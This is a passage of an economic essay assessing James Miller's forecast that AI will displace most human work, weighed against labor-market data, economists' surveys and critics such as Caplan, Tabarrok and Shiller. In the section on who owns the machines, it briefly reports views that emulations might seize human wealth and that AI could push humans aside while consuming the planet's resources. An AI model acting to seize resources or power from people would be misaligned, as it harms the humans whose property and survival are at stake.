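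Miller also told Emerj that the world was getting much richer, especially in the quality of what people consume, and mentioned free sites such as Wikipedia and YouTube. Wage figures can leave out these gains. But if things that make up a tenth of a household's budget become free and other prices stay the same, its income goes only about 11% further, which can't make up for the loss of most of a wage.

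On inequality among workers, he said in the same interview that "the advantage to being really smart keeps going up". At least for education, this trend was real, but it stopped at about the time he spoke. According to *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* (Katz, 2025), US wage inequality rose substantially from 1980 to around 2015, and the pay gap between college graduates and other workers widened. Since then, that gap has been flat and wage inequality has narrowed modestly, though both remain high.

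Katz also attributes only part of the earlier rise to machines. Computers increased the demand for graduates while the growth of schooling slowed, from nearly 0.8 years per decade for Americans born between 1876 and 1951 to 0.27 years per decade for those born later. Rising returns to education account for 75% of the growth in wage inequality from 1980 to 2000, but only 33% from 2000 to 2023. A college degree is an imperfect measure of being "really smart", so the smartest people may have kept gaining. In one version of Korinek and Suh's model, an ever smaller group of "superstar" workers earns ever higher wages while automation devalues the labor of most others.

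### Who owns the machines

Hanson later described a world of emulations in *The Age of Em*, where ordinary humans mostly enjoy a comfortable retirement on their investments, but he called them marginalized. Bryan Caplan, another economist, objected on Econlib in 2016 that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginalized if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets. By the same reasoning, he wrote, humans who owned the emulation economy would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge".

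Caplan's objection is sound for humans as a group, but it does not hold for a person who owns no shares, land or house when wages collapse. The argument in *Singularity Rising* also fails to cover such people if the investors it describes are only a minority.

Taxes could make up for lost wages. If wages are 60% of income and disappear while output doubles, a 30% tax on the new total would replace every lost dollar. If output grows tenfold, 6% is enough. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, a chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, argues that under plausible conditions governments could compensate the losers without distorting the economy, even in a "singularity" where machines dominate human labor. Trammell thinks full automation might even make redistribution more popular, because taxing robots doesn't discourage them from working. But a reader of his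 post worried that owners who received nearly all the income would also gain political power and use it to weaken the welfare state.

Miller's 2026 essay treats redistribution as possible rather than likely, and makes it part of his answer to who would buy the goods if nobody earned wages. Governments could pay benefits and buy defense and care, owners would spend their profits, and automated firms would buy computing power and energy from one another. He is right that total demand need not collapse, since the money from each sale becomes somebody's income. But if owners receive most of that income and share little, the economy will produce mostly what owners want.

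Miller does not apply his argument about international competition to taxes. If a country that protects jobs loses business to its rivals, a country that taxes machines heavily may lose machines too. Governments could tax land, which can't move abroad, or agree on common tax rates, but either would require political decisions by people whose labor no longer gave them any bargaining power. Miller concludes that people's future would then depend on whoever controls the machines. Those in control could support billions of people in comfort, or dominate or kill them.

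Owning assets might not help in that case. Caplan made a similar point against Hanson, who had argued that emulations would respect human property because they relied on the same legal and financial systems. Caplan replied that emulations could live through millennia in one human year, so even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, the chance per human year would be around 40%. At that rate, humans would have less than a 1% chance of keeping their property for ten years. Caplan himself expected people to copy only docile workers, which would make the risk much smaller. Miller is more pessimistic about AI in general, and told Khan there was a 90% chance it would eventually push humans aside as it consumed the planet's resources, after 10 to 20 very good years for the economy.

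## How job loss would unfold: history, Miller's forecast and labor market data

Machines have destroyed jobs for more than two centuries without leaving most people out of work, so Miller has to explain why AI would be different. In his 2026 essay, he grants that the Luddites were right to fear machines that destroyed skilled textile work. But cheaper clothing and higher output created work for mechanics, haulers and clerks. People who left farms went into mills, mines and railroads. When factories later needed fewer people, workers moved into offices, hospitals, schools and shops.

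Miller thinks these moves were possible because each machine took over particular tasks and left people with broad mental abilities that no machine had. A farmhand replaced by a harvester could learn to run a loom, and his granddaughter could learn to keep accounts. If AI has those abilities too, it can also do the job the displaced worker would have moved to. In the task framework, new tasks would still appear, but machines would do them.

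History can't show whether this is right, because no earlier machine had such abilities. But it does include forecasts that expected too much too soon. *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, a November 2026 article in Chicago Booth Review, notes that Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do, so his error tells us little about what would happen to jobs if such machines existed.

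Geoffrey Hinton's mistaken forecast about radiologists is more relevant to Miller. About ten years ago Hinton, an AI pioneer, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 approved AI imaging products, yet radiologists are in short supply. The article draws on *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, to explain why AI hasn't replaced them. Radiologists also check findings against the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, talk to people and sign the report, and these tasks are hard to separate from reading the scan.

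Miller thinks many jobs survived earlier software because people had to handle exceptions, recover from mistakes and take the blame, and that AI is now starting to handle exceptions too. If so, radiology might be at an early stage of the process he describes. But Hinton's forecast failed even though its technical premise was roughly right, and Miller's could fail in the same way.

According to MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, David Autor said in June 2026 that he did not expect human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how to lose all economic value. Miller's argument doesn't require them to, since a skill can keep some value and still pay very little.

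Miller expects physical work to remain a refuge for longer. An office worker who loses her job to software could become a care assistant. But if many do the same, they will push down pay in care work, especially in jobs that need little training.

### The comparison with horses

Miller compares workers in this position to horses. Engines replaced horses even though breeders kept producing stronger horses and manufacturers kept improving horse equipment. A horse still had to rest, heal and reproduce one foal at a time, while factories could build engines in bulk and the engines could run continuously. Miller expects people to become better educated and more productive too, but to be replaced anyway if AI improves faster and costs less.

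Tabarrok has replied that people, unlike horses, can use machines to produce far more, as a farmer does with a tractor. People can also learn new tasks, and they own the machines. When farming and transport became cheaper, consumers spent the savings on things that horses could not provide. But he expects the owners of AI to spend much of their income on things that people can provide, such as health care and restaurant service.

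Unlike horses, people can also vote for taxes, benefits and rules that require human workers. But votes and assets protect incomes more directly than they protect jobs. The difference that matters most for employment is that people can learn new tasks, and this helps only while they can learn some valuable tasks faster or more cheaply than AI can.

One of Tabarrok's critics pointed out that horses did well for a while after steam engines and trains arrived, because their labor became more productive. Engines that could do the rest of the horses' work came later. A machine, or an early version of it, can complement labor for years before replacing it. The horse comparison is therefore more useful as a warning about timing than as proof that people will share the horses' fate.

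### The sequence in the 2026 essay

Miller's forecast begins with cheaper software. Suppose an insurer could save $50,000 a year by automating the approval of small claims, but programmers would charge $200,000 to build the system. It would take four years to recover the cost, so the insurer might not bother. If AI lets an office manager build the system for $20,000, it pays for itself in about five months. Miller expects that many tasks once too minor or messy for a software project will become worth automating. AI may also speed up the development of better AI coding systems, which companies can distribute much faster than they can manufacture machines.

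In the next stage, openings fall for work that people do entirely on a screen, such as bookkeeping, customer support, basic research and routine programming. Recent graduates suffer first, because junior office jobs contain the most standardized part of a profession. The insurer might hire six graduates instead of ten. Nobody gets fired, so the change would not appear in layoff figures.

Workers who still have jobs then lose bargaining power. A manager who expects software to do more of the work next year has less reason to raise pay, offer promotions or train beginners. Firms used to need beginners because some of them later became experienced staff, but a firm that expects AI to improve faster than its trainees may no longer see that need. Students notice, and fewer enter the profession.

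Miller expects the largest job losses to come only when firms redesign their work. At first, firms would add AI to existing procedures and have people check the output, which would save little labor. Later they would learn to produce as much with far fewer people, and software agents inside the firm would look for more tasks to automate. Competitors would have to follow or accept higher costs. Finally, money and engineering effort would move to robots. Employers would redesign warehouses, hospitals and building sites around machines that don't need breaks, and the few remaining human workers would be expensive by comparison.

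The first stage could also create work. Miller says that as code becomes cheap, the hard part becomes deciding what software should exist and judging whether it works. If people remain better than AI at this, cheaper software could increase demand for their work. His conclusion holds only if AI takes over these decisions too.

The essay gives no dates, but Miller gave some in his interview with Razib Khan, which probably took place in about 2024. The podcast's undated notes mention that the two men met in 2008 and that more than 15 years had passed since Miller began forming his ideas. Miller expected people in the next generation to change careers roughly every five years as their jobs became redundant, and humans to become obsolete around 2050. By this forecast, a person who was 22 in 2024 would have about five careers before becoming obsolete at around 48.

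This forecast is milder in one respect than the essay, in which the refuge is already starting to close. People can change careers every five years only if new jobs they can do keep appearing, so the refuge would have to last, in some form, for another quarter of a century.

### When people act on what they expect

Some of the effects could begin before AI can replace workers. In his 2023 chapter, Miller argued that people may study less if they expect AI to make their skills obsolete. If a degree costs $150,000 in fees and lost pay and raises a graduate's pay by $15,000 a year, it takes ten years to pay off, ignoring interest. A student who expects the advantage to last only five years would expect to lose $75,000, and might reasonably decide not to enroll, even if AI later turned out to progress slowly.

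The chapter also discusses politicians borrowing more in anticipation of a boom. Saving less, which the chapter considers possible, would be an expensive mistake in the future Miller's book describes, where wages collapse and investors do well.

Robert Shiller, who won the 2013 Nobel Prize in economics, made the related argument in June 2026 that fear of AI could itself cause the unemployment people fear. According to the Chinese news service Cailian Press (2026), he pointed out that only about 2% of American households owned stocks in 1929, so the crash alone could not have caused the Great Depression. Consumers cut their spending because they had become unsure of their future incomes. He also recalled that the press blamed factory machines for the recession of 1957–58, which economists later saw as an ordinary downturn. He cited reports that fear of AI was adding to hiring freezes and had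 helped push consumer confidence to a record low. Cirrone (2026), in *Nobel economist warns AI doomsday job fears could become self-fulfilling prophecy*, reported that Shiller considers the fear warranted but thinks people should temper it.

Shiller and Miller both expect firms to stop hiring because of what those firms believe about AI. Shiller thinks the belief could do harm even if it is false, but that the harm should pass once people see that machines have not taken the jobs. Miller expects the jobs not to come back because he thinks the belief is broadly true.

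### Employment data

The best-known evidence on junior hiring comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They used monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, and compared occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after controlling for firm-wide shocks. Employment of experienced workers remained stable.

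The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* extends the data to June 2026. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors found no sign of job displacement across the economy, but employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Most of the gap came from reduced hiring, not from workers losing their jobs. Leng Mou (2026), writing for the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that the gap on the same measure was about 15% in July 2025.

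This looks a lot like the second stage of Miller's sequence. Employment fell mainly in occupations where AI substitutes for human tasks, and was flat or rising where AI complements them. But base pay changed little, which is not what one would expect from Miller's argument about bargaining power.

It is also uncertain whether AI caused the gap. The gap persists when the researchers exclude technology firms or control for rising interest rates, but it shrinks when they control for education. Some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Leng adds that the newer results are more sensitive to how the researchers control for changes in a firm's overall hiring. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors call their findings early, descriptive indicators.

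Other researchers have found the same pattern of slower hiring without more layoffs. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations were not leaving or losing their jobs any faster, but they were taking longer to find new ones. A standard formula shows why this is enough to raise unemployment:

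u = s / (s + f)

Here u is the long-run unemployment rate, s is the share of employed workers who become unemployed each month, and f is the share of unemployed workers who find a job each month. If s is 1% and f is 25%, unemployment is 3.8%. If f drops to 20% and s stays the same, unemployment rises to 4.8% with no increase in layoffs.

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

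Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such effect on graduates. They used the Current Population Survey, a US government household survey, to study unemployment in June, July and August 2026, which they thought might be the first summer when enough workplaces used AI for an effect to be visible. Recent graduates' unemployment rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

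These results are compatible with those of Brynjolfsson and his coauthors. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop, employment in an exposed occupation falls but unemployment doesn't rise. Her pay and prospects suffer, but workers have long adjusted to machines this way.

The wider labor market was weak in 2026 but had not collapsed. In November, the economy was adding only about 50,000 jobs a month, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI boom hits its ‘final stages’ as Anthropic goes public* (2026). EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment. Anthropic's chief executive had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, but in July even the company's head of economics saw no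 significant effect on the US labor market, Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*.

### Junior and senior work

Jason Furman chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, which had about 35 staff. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did when he ran it. He had earlier worked there as a junior staffer under President Clinton, writing memos and tracking data. He thinks AI under senior direction could do 95% of that job but could not do the chair's, which is mostly meetings, briefings and testimony.

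Furman attributes the difference to the mix of tasks, not to talent or seniority. He thinks many junior staff at the National Economic Council, which manages the policy process, are safer than some senior economists at his old council, because the junior staff spend their time running meetings and building coalitions. Measures of AI exposure are likely to miss such differences between similar jobs.

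Furman's estimate supports Miller on junior screen work but contradicts him, for now, on much of the rest. It also raises a problem for employers, since Furman learned to be chair partly by doing the job that AI could now do. The firms in Miller's forecast would not worry about this, because they expect AI to be able to do the senior jobs by the time they run out of senior people. If they are wrong, they will face a shortage of senior people. Furman's figures are one person's judgment, and many of his former colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version of the claim.

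### What economists forecast

Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, sponsored a survey of 120 economists and labor market experts in July 2026. Several of the AI questions had between 70 and 100 respondents. A small majority, 52%, expected AI to be at least a mild drag on US employment over the next year, while 35% expected a net gain and 13% no effect. Fifty-seven percent expected AI to lower the pay of college-educated workers, and 34% expected it to lower the pay of workers without a degree. The panel still expected unemployment to rise only from 4.2% to about 4.4% by the end of the year. When panelists named the occupations that would lose the most jobs from AI and those that would gain the most, software development was near the top of both lists.

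The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey with a longer horizon, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all industrial and household tasks faster than people.

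Even in that scenario, the median economist expected labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the decline to AI. A fall to 55% would remove about one in eight people from the labor force, whereas Miller would expect machines like these to remove most people from it.

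The economists' reasons for expecting small effects included slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and the decades firms took to reorganize around electricity and computers. Miller also expects a delay while firms redesign their work, but he thinks it will end. A gap of 20 years between the machines of 2030 and the forecast for 2050 seems long if the machines can also run the firms. But the economists were uncertain, and their 80% range for participation in 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%. ABC7 San Francisco's *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reported that hundreds of economists also signed an open letter in July 2026 about the risk that AI could put many people out of work.

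### Bargaining power as the main cause

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank that studies working conditions and pay, argues that AI is unlikely to directly threaten wages or employment. It blames slow wage growth since 1979 on policies that weakened workers, such as allowing the minimum wage to lose value and failing to protect unions. In support, it notes that the internet spread in the late 1990s while unemployment was low and most workers' pay was rising.

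The argument relies on employers having power over wages. Changing jobs is hard, so an employer can pay a carpenter $700 a week even if she adds $900 to output, and a union or a higher minimum wage could win her some of the other $200. But if a machine reduces what she adds to $100, no employer will gain by keeping her at $700, however strong her union is. Better bargaining can raise her pay toward the value of what she adds, and a union might also win her a share of profits, but neither gives the employer a reason to keep her.

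EPI and Miller disagree less about the near future than this suggests. EPI accepts that powerful employers can use technology to take more of a firm's output, and Miller expects workers to lose leverage long before they lose their jobs. EPI's remedies could help in between. EPI also concedes that AI might be the technology that finally harms most workers, though it saw no evidence of this when it wrote, a year or two into the current debate.

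### Whether the forecast can fail

Miller writes that a labor market that looks solid is "weak evidence that labor is safe", since firms may not yet have learned to produce the same output with fewer people. This is reasonable up to a point. Employment should look fairly normal both in the early stages of his sequence, if it is correct, and if he is wrong.

The point can be made exact with Bayes' rule. Let M be the claim that Miller is right and E the observation that the labor market is still solid. Then

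odds of M after seeing E = odds of M before × P(E | M) / P(E | not M)

A reader in 2022 might have given Miller's view a 50% chance of being right, and thought a solid labor market in 2026 was 80% likely if he was right and 95% likely if he was wrong. A solid market in 2026 should then lower her estimate only to about 46%. If the market is still solid in 2040, after years of capable and cheap AI, she might put the likelihoods at 20% and 90%, which should lower her estimate from the original 50% to about 18%.

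Miller's essay gives no timetable, so he could say every year that firms have not finished redesigning their work, and the evidence would stay weak forever. Bank forecasters have a similar problem, but they give dates. Lichtenberg reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman Sachs considers the wave delayed and expects the present market of low hiring and low firing to last one more year. In *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (2026), Noah Smith instead treats the same record as a sign that human labor is doing well.

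Berger (2026) offers a clearer standard in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*. He is reasonably confident that AI will not cause "persistent mass unemployment", meaning unemployment at least as bad as in 2009–13 and longer lasting. He does expect painful changes within and between occupations over years and probably decades. Such unemployment would refute Berger if AI rather than an ordinary recession caused it. Its absence would not by itself refute Miller, because people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed, and others may take jobs at very low pay.

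Better tests would look for the changes Miller predicts, in the order he predicts them. The gap for young workers should spread to experienced ones, and pay in exposed occupations should start to fall. Firms that have redesigned their work should produce more with fewer employees, and the people they no longer need should find only worse jobs, or none. Later, as robots improve, the same should happen in nursing, care and construction. If these changes came in roughly this order and continued through an economic recovery, Miller's explanation would look much stronger than Shiller's.

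Miller's forecast would look weaker if the gap for young workers closed while AI kept improving and spreading, or if many displaced office workers moved into new occupations at similar pay. The strongest evidence against it would be if firms that had already rebuilt their work around AI were again competing to hire and train beginners.
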